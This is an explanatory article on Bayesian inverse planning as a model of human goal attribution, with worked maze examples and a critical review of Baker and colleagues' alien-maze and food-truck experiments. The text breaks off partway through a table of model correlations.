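# Bayesian Inverse Planning as a Model of How People Attribute Goals, and as a Standard for Measures of Agency

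## Planning, and planning run backwards

Bayesian inverse planning is a mathematical model of how people infer someone's goals from their actions. In this model, the observer has a rough idea of how a sensible agent would pursue each of several possible goals, and judges a goal more likely the better it explains what the agent did. Cognitive scientists developed the model to explain human judgments, while researchers on artificial intelligence and the theory of agency use closely related mathematics to score the extent to which a system pursues goals.

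Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) introduce the problem in *Action understanding as inverse planning* with the example of a woman who is walking down a street, pauses, turns and runs back the other way. She may be moving erratically towards a single destination. She may have changed her mind about where to go, or finished one errand, such as posting a letter, and set off on the next. An onlooker can rank these explanations almost at once, without being sure of any of them.

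All the explanations assume that the woman is going somewhere. That assumption is safe for a woman in the street, but much less safe for a dot on a screen, a leaf or a computer program. It therefore helps to separate two questions, because a good method for answering one can be useless for the other. *Goal attribution* means judging which goal an agent has, given that it has one. *Agency attribution* means judging whether something is pursuing a goal at all.

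People constantly attribute goals, and Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *'Obsessed with goals'*, identify prediction and learning as two benefits of doing so. An observer who thinks someone in a kitchen is making coffee expects water, heat and eventually a cup of coffee, and changes the guess to tea when the person reaches for the tea bags. Someone who sees an unfamiliar machine produce coffee learns what the machine is for and how to work it.

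### Two stances

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, the predictor works out what the thing consists of and applies the laws of physics. From the design stance, the predictor assumes that the thing will work as designed, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. From the *intentional stance*, the predictor treats the thing as a rational agent. The predictor works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want, then expects it to act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

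Dennett holds that the intentional stance works superbly for people, well for chess computers and a little even for thermostats. He argues that it adds no predictive power for a lectern. If we suppose that the lectern wants above all to stay where it is, we can correctly predict that a rational lectern will stay there, but we already knew it would and chose the desire to fit. On his view, anyone can adopt the intentional stance towards anything, but how well it then predicts is an objective matter.

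The psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely describe a simpler way of explaining actions, the *teleological stance*, which uses only an action, a goal state and the physical constraints of the situation, without beliefs or desires. Under their principle of rational action, a goal explains an action if the action is the most justifiable way to reach that goal within the constraints. In *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, Csibra and Gergely (1998) illustrate the difference between teleological and mentalistic explanations with the chicken that crossed the road. "To get to the other side" mentions only a future state of the world, while "it wanted to be on the other side" attributes a desire to the chicken.

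Their evidence comes from nine-month-old infants, who watched a small circle jump repeatedly over a rectangle to reach a large circle. After the experimenters removed the rectangle, the infants looked longer, a standard sign of surprise, when the small circle made the same jump than when it went straight across. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe describe a comparison group that had seen the same curved path with no obstacle in the way. Those infants looked equally long at both movements. So the infants expected the straight path only when the earlier jumps had made sense as a way round an obstacle.

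The teleological stance fails when an agent acts on a false belief, because the action then makes no sense given how the world is. Csibra and Gergely suggest that children extend the stance to such cases by adding beliefs and desires while keeping the principle of rational action. Baker and colleagues started from the simpler stance. Their 2009 models use only environment, goal and action, and assume the agent sees its whole surroundings correctly.

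### A maze as a decision problem

Putting numbers on this takes a precise description of the situation and a rule for how agents choose. The description is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which lists the states the world can be in, the actions available in each state, the effects of those actions, and the rewards or costs they bring. Here is a small maze, with a dot that starts at S and two possible goals, A and B:

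```
A . . . . + . . . . B
          .
          .
          S
```

The states are the fourteen squares the dot can occupy. The actions are steps to a neighbouring square, and each step always takes the dot to the intended square. (In some MDPs, such as golf, the effect of an action is uncertain.) Each step has a cost of 1 until the dot reaches its goal, and there are no costs after that. The 2009 mazes follow the same scheme, but also allow diagonal moves at a cost of √2. Standing still has a cost of 1, so waiting only adds to the total.

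Suppose the dot has reached the junction, marked +, and its goal is A. The value of an action is minus the total cost of taking it and then finishing the journey. A step left begins a five-step trip, so its value is −5. A step right or back down has to be undone, so the trip takes seven steps and the value is −7. These figures assume that the dot takes the shortest route from then on. In their earlier paper, Baker and colleagues instead calculate the cost for an agent that continues to make occasional errors.

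A perfectly rational dot would always go left. People are not perfectly rational, and Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, describe the bind this creates. The assumption of rationality carries over to any new setting, since a modeller need only know what the agent values, but decades of experiments by psychologists show it to be false. The usual compromise is to keep the rational planner and let it slip now and then. The *softmax* or *Boltzmann choice rule* does this:

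P(action | goal, environment) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To get the probabilities, one computes the right-hand side for each available action and divides each result by the total, so that they add up to 1. The *rationality parameter* β sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, whatever the values are. When β is large, it takes the best action almost every time. Only the product of β and the values matters, so one can't interpret a β of 2 without knowing the units of cost.

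With β at 1.04, a value that gives round numbers, a dot that wants A goes left from the junction with probability 0.8, and right or back down with probability 0.1 each. The rule makes serious mistakes rarer than minor ones, which seems right. It treats mistakes as random, though many human mistakes are systematic.

### From actions back to goals

So far the reasoning runs forwards, from a goal to likely actions. An observer has the actions and wants the goal. Csibra and Gergely call this an inverse problem, one in which the available information does not fix the answer, because any number of goals could lie behind the same few steps. Bayes' rule handles it by weighing the candidates:

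P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The first term on the right is the likelihood, which comes from the planning model. The second is the *goal prior*, the probability of each goal before the observer sees any action. In this example, A and B start at 0.5 each. The observer learns nothing while the dot climbs the stem of the maze, since each step up is on the shortest path to both goals. The dot then steps left, which has probability 0.8 if the goal is A and 0.1 if it is B. Multiplying by the prior gives 0.40 and 0.05, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.89 for A and 0.11 for B.

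How much the observer learns from the step depends on β:

| β | P(left), goal A | P(right), goal A | P(goal A) after one step left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| 1.04 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.002 | 0.998 |

The result also depends on the prior. An observer who began 80% sure of B would, at β = 1.04, end up favoring A by two to one. The observer can then predict the next step by averaging over both goals, weighted by their new probabilities, which gives a probability of about 0.8 for another step left.

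If the dot moves as the woman did, it takes two steps into the left arm, turns, goes back through the junction and takes two steps into the right arm. The odds rise to 64 to 1 for A, fall back to even, and end at 64 to 1 for B. If the dot's only goal throughout was B, its first two steps were both slips, which has a probability of about 1 in 90. A goal prior that allows for changes of mind, or for errands along the way, can explain the path without assuming two slips. But a long enough list of errands will fit any path, so the prior has to make complicated goals less probable than simple ones.

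Baker and colleagues tested that trade-off in their earlier paper. Sixteen adults watched an animated mouse run to a piece of cheese, after being told that it took more or less direct routes. In one condition, its four runs matched that description. In the other, the mouse kept running to an unmarked spot in the middle of the box before turning to the cheese. After each run, participants rated which of two routes the mouse would take from a new starting place. After the first run, which was the same in both conditions, everyone leaned towards the direct route. Each further run through the spot made participants more confident that the mouse would take the detour. This pattern is expected if evidence can outweigh a prior for simple goals, but a study of sixteen people and one maze offers only limited support. The same group's 2009 experiments tested the idea more rigorously.

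The method has changed little since then. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses the same choice rule and inversion, but also treats the agent's beliefs as unknown.

Engineers call their version *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL). Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI that studies how to act to collect the most reward; IRL starts from the behaviour and recovers the reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, pose the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, and Arora and Doshi (2018) value IRL because nobody has to specify the reward by hand. The psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger, in *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning*, argues that the human ability to reason about other minds can be formalised as IRL. The two fields differ in emphasis. IRL, as *Rational Inverse Reasoning*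 (2025) puts it, looks for a reward that makes the behaviour approximately optimal, while Bayesian inverse planning treats the behaviour as the output of a planner that may be only boundedly rational. Psychologists also need the answer in a form that people would recognise. A table of rewards for every state of the world poorly describes someone who likes coffee with sugar but neither alone, and Jara-Ettinger reports little agreement on whether a reward function corresponds to a goal, a desire or an intention.

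### Why a measure of goal-directedness needs a check

The maze calculation cannot show whether the dot has a goal, because Bayes' rule, as written above, divides all the probability among goals. A marble that rolls down a slight slope into the left arm would also come out as 89% likely to be heading for A. Baker and colleagues acknowledged this. They told participants that the moving figure was an intelligent agent, and they left the inference of agency to later work. They did sketch a two-level model that would first choose between intentional and non-intentional explanations.

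The same path can give very different odds on the two questions. Suppose the dot goes from the junction straight to A, five steps in all. The odds for goal attribution are about 33,000 to 1 in favour of A over B. Agency attribution needs a rival explanation without a goal. A dot that moves at random would take those five steps with a probability of about 2%, against 25% for a goal-pursuing dot, so the evidence favours a goal by only 12 to 1. A dot that always turns left and keeps going would be certain to take this path, so the evidence favours that rival over a goal by 4 to 1. A *goal-directedness measure*, a formula that scores how far the pursuit of a goal explains a system's behaviour, therefore has to include some rival explanation.

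Such a formula would be useful because a thing that pursues a goal will look for another route when someone blocks the first, unlike a thing that follows a fixed routine. Anyone responsible for an AI system would like to know which kind it is, because a restriction that stops a routine may only divert a goal-seeker. Scholars' opinions don't settle the question at present. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) note in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that scholars have long disagreed about whether thermostats and guided torpedoes count as agents, and that the argument has started again over large language models.

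The same paper proves that every system, like Dennett's lectern, can be interpreted as having goals and beliefs, though the interpretation may be trivial. Fitting the formula is therefore not enough to show that a system has goals. If we attribute to a system a goal that it will reach no matter what it does, all of its behaviour is optimal. IRL has the same problem, since a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal.

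So a measure has to score goal-based explanations, and the score depends on β, the goal prior and the rival explanation, which researchers must choose because the mathematics doesn't determine them. Checking those choices requires *ground truth*, meaning independent answers to compare the scores with. Researchers could use what people say when they watch the same behaviour, or a goal that an experimenter gave the system in advance. Both are open to doubt. Baker and colleagues point out that adults get a strong impression of minds from simple moving shapes, even when told not to interpret them that way, and a system may not pursue the goal it was given.

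## Aliens in mazes: the 2009 experiments

A direct way to test inverse planning is to show people a moving dot, give a computer model the same path, and compare people's judgments about where the dot is going with the model's inferences. Baker and colleagues did this in three experiments published in 2009. They wanted to know whether human judgments follow a planning model run backwards, and what sort of goal people assume: one fixed place, a place that can change along the way, or a place reached after first stopping somewhere else. So they tested several models with the same planner and choice rule but different goal priors.

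### The task

In the first two experiments the dot moved on a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high, seen from above. Goal A was always in the upper right corner and goal B in the lower right, while goal C had four possible positions. A wall ran up from the bottom edge, and in half of the mazes it had a gap in the middle. On each move the dot could stay put or step to any of the eight neighbouring squares. As before, each move has a cost, so a rational dot takes the shortest open route to its goal.

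Every path began at the same square. The animation left a trail behind the dot and stopped partway, at a "judgment point." In Experiment 1, sixteen people from MIT's participant pool then chose the likeliest goal and rated the other two against it on a nine-point scale, from equally likely, through half as likely, to extremely unlikely. To compare these ratings with a model's probabilities, the researchers rescaled each person's answers to add up to 1 and then averaged them across participants. Stopping the 36 combinations of maze and path at different points gave 99 different clips. Participants saw the shortest clips first, so nobody judged the start of a path after seeing how it continued.

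The researchers told participants that scientists had collected the videos of an intelligent alien species, and that each alien was heading for a goal. The aliens could pass through gaps but not walls. This cover story made the task clear, but it also established that the aliens were agents before the first clip. Participants could not answer that a dot was drifting or following a fixed routine, and none of the models included that possibility. The experiments are therefore evidence only about goal attribution, and even a perfect match would not show whether people and models agree about which things have goals.

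### Four models

In the simplest model, *M1*, the alien has a single goal, which it keeps until it reaches it. Any departure from the shortest route counts as a mistake, so M1 can account for a wandering path only if β is low.

*M2* allows the goal to change. After each step the alien keeps its goal with probability 1 − γ. Otherwise it draws a goal at random from the whole list, and may draw the same one again. The observer's opinion then changes in this way:

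P(goal now | path so far) ∝ P(latest step | goal now) × Σ P(goal now | previous goal) × P(previous goal | earlier path)

The sum runs over all possible previous goals. It moves the earlier probabilities part of the way back towards an even split before the update on the latest step. So γ sets how fast old evidence fades, and at γ = 0 it doesn't fade and M2 becomes M1.

In *M3*, the alien has a probability κ of having a subgoal on the way to its final goal. The subgoal can be any free square in the maze. With roughly 150 squares and a κ of 0.5, each possible subgoal has a prior probability of about 1 in 300, so a subgoal becomes likely only if it explains much of the path.

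The fourth model, *H*, is a heuristic that uses only the latest step. It is the same as M2 with γ = 1, because if the alien draws a new goal after every step, its earlier steps are not evidence of its current goal.

The models can disagree sharply. Take the small T-shaped maze from the previous section, again with β at 1.04, so that each step along an arm shifts the odds eightfold. The dot takes two steps into the left arm and then two steps back to the junction. The probability of A develops like this:

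| After | M1 | M2 (γ = 0.25) | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| one step left | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| two steps left | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| one step back | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| two steps back | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

M1 weighs all four steps equally and ends without favoring any goal. H reverses its inference at the first step back. M2 gives no clear answer for one step and then strongly favors B, as most people probably would.

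Baker and colleagues present H as a stand-in for theories on which people read goals from simple motion cues, but H is more complex than those theories. It still gets the probability of the latest step from the planner, so an alien that climbs along the wall, away from B, can count as heading for B if the way to B leads over the top. Comparing M2 with H therefore shows whether people use the whole path, but not whether they think about routes, because H also takes routes into account. Testing that would require a cruder rival, such as a rule that picks whichever goal the alien has just moved closer to in a straight line.

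### Experiment 1: judging along the way

When the wall was solid, aliens heading for A and for B had to take the same route until they were past it. Participants gave the two goals similar probabilities up to that point. They lost most of their doubt once the alien had moved a step or so beyond the wall toward one of the goals.

When the wall has a gap, an alien bound for B can save distance by going through it. If the alien climbs over the top instead, it is taking steps that an alien with that goal would probably not take. Participants accordingly rated B much lower than they had for the identical path beside a solid wall. Baker and colleagues describe this as a counterfactual inference, because it depends on a shortcut that the alien would have used if it had wanted B. When the alien went through the gap, participants rated B most likely and A about half as likely.

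The clips that separate the models stop a little later, at judgment points 10 and 11. By point 10 the alien has gone over the wall, and its most recent steps fit A and B equally well. Participants still rated A nearly twice as likely as B because of the alien's earlier route. M1, M2 and M3 reproduce this preference, while H rates the two goals about equally. At point 11, in some of the clips, the alien steps clearly towards B, and participants switched to B at once. M2 and H also switch, M3 does so only weakly, and M1 still rates A higher because it does not discount old evidence. Only M2 matches participants' judgments in both kinds of clip.

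Partial forgetting makes the difference. Suppose there are only two goals, and an observer is 95% sure of A as the alien gets past the wall. The alien then takes four steps that fit both goals equally. Under M1 the observer is still 95% sure of A, and under H only 50% sure. Under M2, with γ at 0.25, confidence in A falls to 64%.

To compare the models over all the clips, the researchers correlated each model's probabilities with the average ratings. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of numbers lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. M2 and M3 have an extra parameter and so can fit noise more easily. To allow for this, the researchers chose each model's parameters on one part of the data and measured the correlation on the rest, a procedure called cross-validation. Baker (2012), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, a doctoral thesis that includes the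 study, gives the details: for Experiment 1, 10,000 random splits, each with 50 data points for fitting. The average correlations for all three experiments were:

| Model | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1, one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| M2, changing goals | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| M3, subgoals | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| H, latest step only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

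In Experiment 1 the heuristic does almost as well as the best model, scoring 0.96 against 0.97. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.032) but too small to support much of an argument. It is small because most of the clips are easy. When an alien heads straight for something, its last step is enough to identify its goal, and all four models agree.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that H's large errors matter more than its average fit. Those errors all come from the gap mazes at points 10 and 11, where the theory predicts that memory of the path should matter. This is a good reply, but it means that the case for M2 over H in Experiment 1 depends on a small set of clips that the researchers designed to distinguish the two models, and that the overall correlation adds little support.

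### Experiment 2: judging with hindsight

In Experiment 2, another sixteen people watched each path up to its last judgment point. A red cross then marked an earlier spot on the trail, and they rated which goal the alien "had in mind" when it was there. The experiment used 95 such clips, all made from the paths in Experiment 1.

M1 and M3 do badly here because both assume that the alien has the same final goal throughout, so for a given path they return the same answer wherever the cross is. Participants' answers changed with the position of the cross. They were less certain about the early part of a path, and increasingly favoured the eventual goal as the cross moved towards the end. Asking what an alien had in mind at a particular moment may itself suggest that its mind could change, and Baker and colleagues concede that the task may have biased people in that direction.

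The best setting for M2 was γ = 0.65, up from 0.25 in Experiment 1. With three goals, a third of all redraws land on the same goal again, so under M2 the goal actually changes after 43% of steps in Experiment 2 and 17% in Experiment 1. Over a dozen steps, that is an average of about five changes in Experiment 2 and two in Experiment 1. People watching the clips are unlikely to have thought the aliens changed goals that often. γ more plausibly measures how much people discount evidence from distant parts of the path, and the researchers call goal switching an "adaptive forgetting factor". But if γ measures forgetting, the success of M2 is weaker evidence that people have the idea of a changing goal, which its goal prior was meant to capture.

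An earlier version of the work helps in judging how good a correlation of 0.95 is. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007), in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, reported the same two tasks with two groups of sixteen people and almost the same clips. (The labels M2 and M3 are swapped in that paper.) One group's hindsight ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with the ratings that the other group gave along the way. Other people's answers to a different question therefore predict the hindsight ratings about as well as H does, and M2 predicts them modestly better.

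The 2007 and 2009 papers have such similar designs and numbers that they probably report largely the same data, so the earlier one shouldn't count as a replication. They differ on one point, the subgoal model's best score on the hindsight task, which was 0.78 in 2007 and 0.59 in 2009. If the ratings are the same, something in how the researchers set up that model changed its score by almost 0.2.

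### Experiment 3: predicting a new route

Someone who goes home from work by way of a particular corner might have an errand there, or might just have wandered. If the same person also passes that corner on the way home from the doctor's and from a meeting across town, an errand becomes a much better explanation. Experiment 3 tested whether people reason this way. It extended the group's earlier study of a mouse and a piece of cheese, which used a single maze and two conditions.

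Twenty-three people watched aliens travel to a small orange triangle on a grid of 17 by 8 squares. Each alien made up to four trips, each from a different starting square. After every trip, participants saw two routes the alien might take from a new starting square, one straight to the triangle and the other through a particular unmarked square. They rated which route was more likely on a scale from 1 to 9.

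The trips were of four kinds:

- direct trips over the top of a wall that stood in the way;
- detours to the same part of the maze by aliens that started on the triangle's side of the wall, and had no need to go there;
- direct trips across open space;
- detours across open space.

The unmarked square could be near the triangle or far from it, which made eight conditions in all.

Participants came to expect the indirect route after watching detours, but not after watching direct trips. They became surer with each detour, and larger detours persuaded them more than small ones. The most telling comparison was with the aliens that climbed over the wall. These aliens also passed through a common midpoint on every trip, but the wall was the reason, and participants did not infer a subgoal.

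M3 reproduces all of this, as a rough calculation shows. At its best setting, κ = 0.6, the prior favours an alien with no subgoal over an alien with a subgoal at one particular square by about 90 to 1. Suppose that each detour is ten times as probable if the square is a subgoal than if the alien slipped. After one trip the odds are 9 to 1 against the subgoal. After two they are roughly even, and after three they are better than 10 to 1 in favour. Starting the trips in different places helps identify the subgoal, because a single path runs through many squares that could be the subgoal, while paths from several directions may have only one square in common.

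The other models fail for different reasons. M1 predicts the direct route every time, whatever the alien did before, and its correlation with the ratings is close to zero. M2 and H had no natural way to carry a goal from one trip to another, so the researchers had them learn from the example trips how often the alien aimed for each of the two places. These models could learn that the alien spends half its time heading for the midpoint, but not that it goes there first.

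That makes the comparison rather one-sided, since M3 was the only model that could represent subgoals, which the experiment was about. The difference between 0.96 and 0.54 mostly confirms that people can think in terms of subgoals. The better evidence for Bayesian inference itself is that M3 matches the rate at which people's judgments shifted from trip to trip, and the order in which the eight conditions convinced them.

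### How much the fit proves

A model's probabilities can correlate highly with people's without matching them. If a model gave two goals 90% and 10% every time that people gave them 60% and 40%, the correlation would still be perfect. In Experiment 3 the researchers also standardized the model's odds, removing their average and spread, before comparing them with the ratings. This is sensible for a nine-point scale, but it means that a model could be far too confident overall, or favor the direct route too much, without lowering the correlation. High correlations show that people and the model mostly agree on which cases are clearer than others, but not that they agree on how clear the cases are. This difference matters to anyone who wants to use human ratings as ground truth for a measure that gives probabilities.

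The correlations that Baker and colleagues report are also with averaged ratings, so they don't establish how well the model fits individuals. If eight people are certain of A and eight are certain of B, their average is an even split, which looks exactly like a Bayesian observer's graded opinion. In *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, Nakahashi and Yamada (2018) had 47 participants watch an agent collect some of the coloured parts it needed to make a product, and rate four candidates for what the product would be. Inverse planning had a correlation of 0.765 with the averaged ratings, but its correlation with each person's separate ratings averaged only 0.513. Averaging removes individual quirks and noise, and the model fits what is left. Nakahashi and Yamada chose their tasks to expose weaknesses in inverse planning, so the model may well fit individuals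 better in the 2009 mazes.

Another difficulty is that the best value of β for the winning model varied widely, from 2 in Experiment 1 to 0.5 in Experiment 2 and 5 in Experiment 3. These values imply very different behavior. If each move costs 1 and an alien must choose between the best step and one that wastes two moves, it prefers the best step by less than 3 to 1 when β is 0.5, by 55 to 1 when β is 2, and by about 22,000 to 1 when β is 5.

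Baker and colleagues offer reasonable explanations for the different values of β. In Experiment 2 they told participants that the scientists did not really know how the aliens chose their destinations. This could have made the aliens seem more erratic, and judging with hindsight may be harder. In Experiment 3 the paths were straighter. But if those explanations are right, β reflects the wording of the instructions, the difficulty of the task and the straightness of the paths, as well as any belief about how rational aliens are. According to Baker, the team tried values from 0.5 to 5. The lowest and highest best-fitting values are at the ends of that range, so the true best values may lie beyond it.

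The same appendix shows that the choice of parameters hardly affected the result in Experiment 1. M2's correlation with the ratings was above 0.9 at all 200 combinations of β and γ tested, so the good fit is unlikely to be a result of tuning. But the ratings therefore provide little evidence about which values are right, and a researcher who needs a β for a measure of goal-directedness can't get one from these data.

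### Which goal prior?

The goal prior M2 performs best in the first two experiments but poorly in the third, where M3 performs best. Baker and colleagues propose that people choose a kind of goal to suit what they are watching, and that this choice is itself Bayesian. An observer would find the goal prior that makes all the paths in the experiment most probable, then use it to judge each path. Without this proposal, the researchers could seem to have a different model for each result.

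They support the idea with a calculation that doesn't use the human ratings. For each experiment, they calculate the probability of the aliens' paths under each model, averaging over its goals and parameter values. M2 gives the highest probability to the paths in Experiments 1 and 2, and M3 to those in Experiment 3. In each experiment, that model also best fits the human ratings.

The agreement is striking, but it extends only to the top-ranked model. In Experiment 1, H comes second at matching people and last at explaining the paths, behind even M1. In Experiment 2, M3 comes second at explaining the paths, although its correlation with people is only 0.58. Experiments 1 and 2 also share their paths, so the three experiments provide only two sets of paths. Researchers could test the proposal's prediction that the same person should judge the same clip differently after watching a series of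 aliens that run errands than after watching a series that change their minds.

The experimenters designed the paths. *Satisficing Mentalizing* (2019) points out that researchers in this line of work usually handcraft the behaviour that participants and models see, and it instead used recordings of people finding their way through mazes. Handcrafted paths help to distinguish between models but are less useful for showing how well a model would handle ordinary behaviour, because a researcher who draws a path to represent a change of mind or an errand has already decided what there is to infer from it.

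### What might be going on in people's heads

Even if the fit is as good as it looks, it does not show that people carry out these calculations, or even that they rely on a theory of rational action. They might instead imagine themselves in the alien's place, consider what they would do to reach each goal, and pick the goal that leads to the observed path. Baker and colleagues accept that their models are compatible with either account.

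Baker adds that people may instead have learned, from watching others walk around, which movements tend to go with which destinations. In a maze all these mechanisms give much the same answers, because people are good at finding their way and have watched others do it all their lives. The mechanisms should give different answers where people behave irrationally. Someone who relies on simulation would reproduce other people's mistakes, while someone who relies on a theory of rationality would fail to expect them. Baker cites evidence that people tend to expect others to be more rational than they really are, which favours the theory-based account, but this evidence comes from tasks other than the maze experiments.

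The researchers also gave the models information that participants did not have: the cost of each step, the softmax rule and the fact that every move succeeds. They argue that people bring equivalent knowledge from everyday life, and say that future research should test this.

### Later tests

Later researchers have changed the task to make it a harder test of inverse planning. In Nakahashi and Yamada's study, the model did worst when the agent still had several kinds of part to collect, which left many plans open. They suggest that observers attend mainly to the plans that are easy to foresee instead of considering every plan. A model with this bias had a correlation of 0.916 with the averaged ratings, against 0.765 for full inverse planning. The study used nine tasks, all chosen to make the two models disagree, so it doesn't give a fair estimate of how often inverse planning goes wrong.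 It does give a reason to doubt that the 2009 results would carry over to settings with many more routes than a small maze with one wall.

The 2009 models also assume that every available goal is equally likely before the alien moves. *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky, 2024) tested that assumption with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target square. In the preregistered study, 100 participants first tried to solve the puzzles, some of which were impossible, and then judged which of two targets another player was aiming for. In some trials they judged before the player had moved.

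In these trials, when only one of the targets was reachable, people tended to favour it, and overall 61% of the choices were for solvable goals. Most people were only slightly confident when solvability was the main difference between the targets, but many were very confident when the solvable target was also easy. Zhang and colleagues think the preference may be for easier goals in general, with impossible goals as the extreme of difficulty. Once the player had moved, people relied mostly on the moves and hardly at all on solvability. So the uniform prior is wrong, but in this task the error was small and the first informative action largely removed it.

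Zhang and colleagues also found that people use pauses to infer a player's goal. If one target is easy to reach and the other is hard, a player who stops to think is more likely to be after the hard one. When participants solved the puzzles themselves, they spent about 2.8 seconds on the key step for an easy target and 7.8 seconds for a difficult one. The 2009 models cannot use this evidence because their only input is the sequence of squares. Zhang and colleagues add a second term to the likelihood, the probability of the thinking times given the goal, and apply Bayes' rule as before.

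Other studies have replaced different parts of the 2009 set-up. In mazes with keys and locked doors, *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) reports that a planner with limited foresight fits human judgments better than the softmax rule does. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) drops the list of marked goals. Its participants watched someone spell a word with lettered blocks and had to think of candidate words for themselves. This raises the question of where possible goals come from, which did not arise when the goals were marked A, B and C. Most studies still supply the list. In the goal trials of *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026), for example, participants see a hand act on building blocks and then move a slider between two finished arrangements.

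## Adding beliefs and social goals: food trucks, helpers and hinderers

The aliens in the 2009 mazes could see the whole grid, so the models had to treat any detour as a slip, a change of goal or an errand. People also take detours because they don't know what is round the corner, or are wrong about it. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) extended inverse planning to infer what an agent believes as well as what it wants.

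The main example is a hungry student who leaves an office to buy lunch from a food truck. There are three trucks, Korean (K), Lebanese (L) and Mexican (M), but campus has only two parking spots, and on some days one stays empty. The student can see K in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. The student walks past K and round the building, finds L there, turns back and eats at K. People who watched this judged that the student liked M best, then K, then L, and had expected to find M behind the building. M never appears in the scene, so a model in which agents take the shortest route to their goals can't produce this judgment.

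### Planning without seeing everything

An MDP describes an agent that always knows the state of the world. In a *partially observable MDP* (POMDP), the agent has only observations, which may fit several states. A POMDP therefore includes a rule for what the agent observes in each state, and the agent has a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each possible state of the world. Here the student is uncertain about which trucks are in which spots.

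The modelled student observes whatever is in a clear line of sight, updates the belief by Bayes' rule, and plans from the new belief. In planning, the student weighs the reward of eating at each truck against a small penalty for every step. As before, a softmax rule allows for occasional mistakes.

For such a planner it can be rational to go and look. Suppose that checking the far spot adds six steps to the trip, whether the student then eats there or comes back to K, and that each step costs 1. If *p* is the student's probability that M is behind the building, checking is worthwhile when

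p × (value of M − value of K) > 6

If M is worth 12 more than K, the student has to think M is more likely than not to be there. If M is worth 60 more, a probability of just over 0.1 is enough. The same first steps can therefore come from a mild preference for M and a confident belief that it is there, or from a strong preference and a belief that it probably isn't. Baker gives the example of Harold, who arrives at a locked library on a Sunday. Harold may have thought it was open, or he may need a book badly enough to cross campus in case it was.

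So an observer can't work out the desire first and the belief afterwards. For a single step, the 2017 model infers them together:

P(beliefs, desires, percept, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | percept, old belief) × P(percept | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation)

The terms on the right-hand side are, from left to right, the planner, the belief update, the rule for what the student can see, and the prior. For a longer path, the model repeats the calculation at each step. It assumes that the student's desires stay the same, while beliefs can change.

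### The student who turned back

A simplified version of the scene shows how one path can reveal both a belief and a desire. Suppose the student is certain, rightly or wrongly, that the far spot holds L, M or nothing. The three trucks can be ranked in six ways, which gives 18 combinations of belief and ranking, and the observer starts by treating them all as equally likely. Suppose also that the student never makes a mistake in acting on their belief and ranking, and will always walk further for a truck they prefer.

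Going round the building rules out the belief that nothing is there. The student must either expect L and prefer it to K, or expect M and prefer it to K. The student then finds L and turns back. Someone who preferred L to K would have stayed, so only one of the 18 combinations is left, in which the student expected M and ranks M above K and K above L.

Other paths are less informative:

| What the student does | Combinations left | Favourite truck | Expected in the far spot |
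|---|---|---|---|
| goes straight to K | 12 | K 50%, L 25%, M 25% | nothing 50%, L 25%, M 25% |
| goes round the building; the clip stops there | 6 | L 50%, M 50% | L 50%, M 50% |
| looks, then returns to K | 1 | M 100% | M 100% |
| looks, then goes on to L | 5 | L 60%, M 40% | L 60%, M 40% |

The full model uses degrees of belief and allows slips, so its inferences are less extreme. Like those of the people in the experiment, they are stronger when the student goes to look than when the student heads straight for K. The model also matches a subtler effect in clips that end with the student behind the building, where the student pauses for one frame. If a truck is in the far spot, people take the pause as a weak sign that the student wanted a different one. If the spot is empty, the pause doesn't help them tell which truck the student wanted.

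### How well the model fits

Sixteen people from MIT's participant pool took part in the first experiment. After each animation, they rated how much the student liked each truck, and how strongly the student had believed at first that the far spot held L, M or nothing. The screen showed what the student could see at each moment. The researchers made 78 scenes by varying the trucks, the building, the starting place and the path.

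In the second experiment, participants inferred what the student had seen. Three carts, Afghan (A), Burmese (B) and Colombian (C), stood in the north, west and east spots, but participants could not see which was where. They knew that the student liked A best and C least, and that A and B might be closed. The 176 participants, recruited online, rated the six possible arrangements of carts based on the student's path, with 19 paths in total. In one path, the student looks at the north spot, walks far enough to see the west spot, then returns to eat at the north one. Participants overwhelmingly put B in the north and A in the west. The student would have reason to turn back without checking the east spot if A was in the west but closed.

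The researchers compared the full model with three simpler ones. *TrueBelief* assumes that the agent knows where everything is. *NoCost* makes walking free. *MotionHeuristic* is a cue-based model, which doesn't plan at all and predicts the ratings from whether the agent moves towards or away from each spot. The cross-validated correlations with average ratings were:

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | What the student saw |
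|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| TrueBelief | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| NoCost | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
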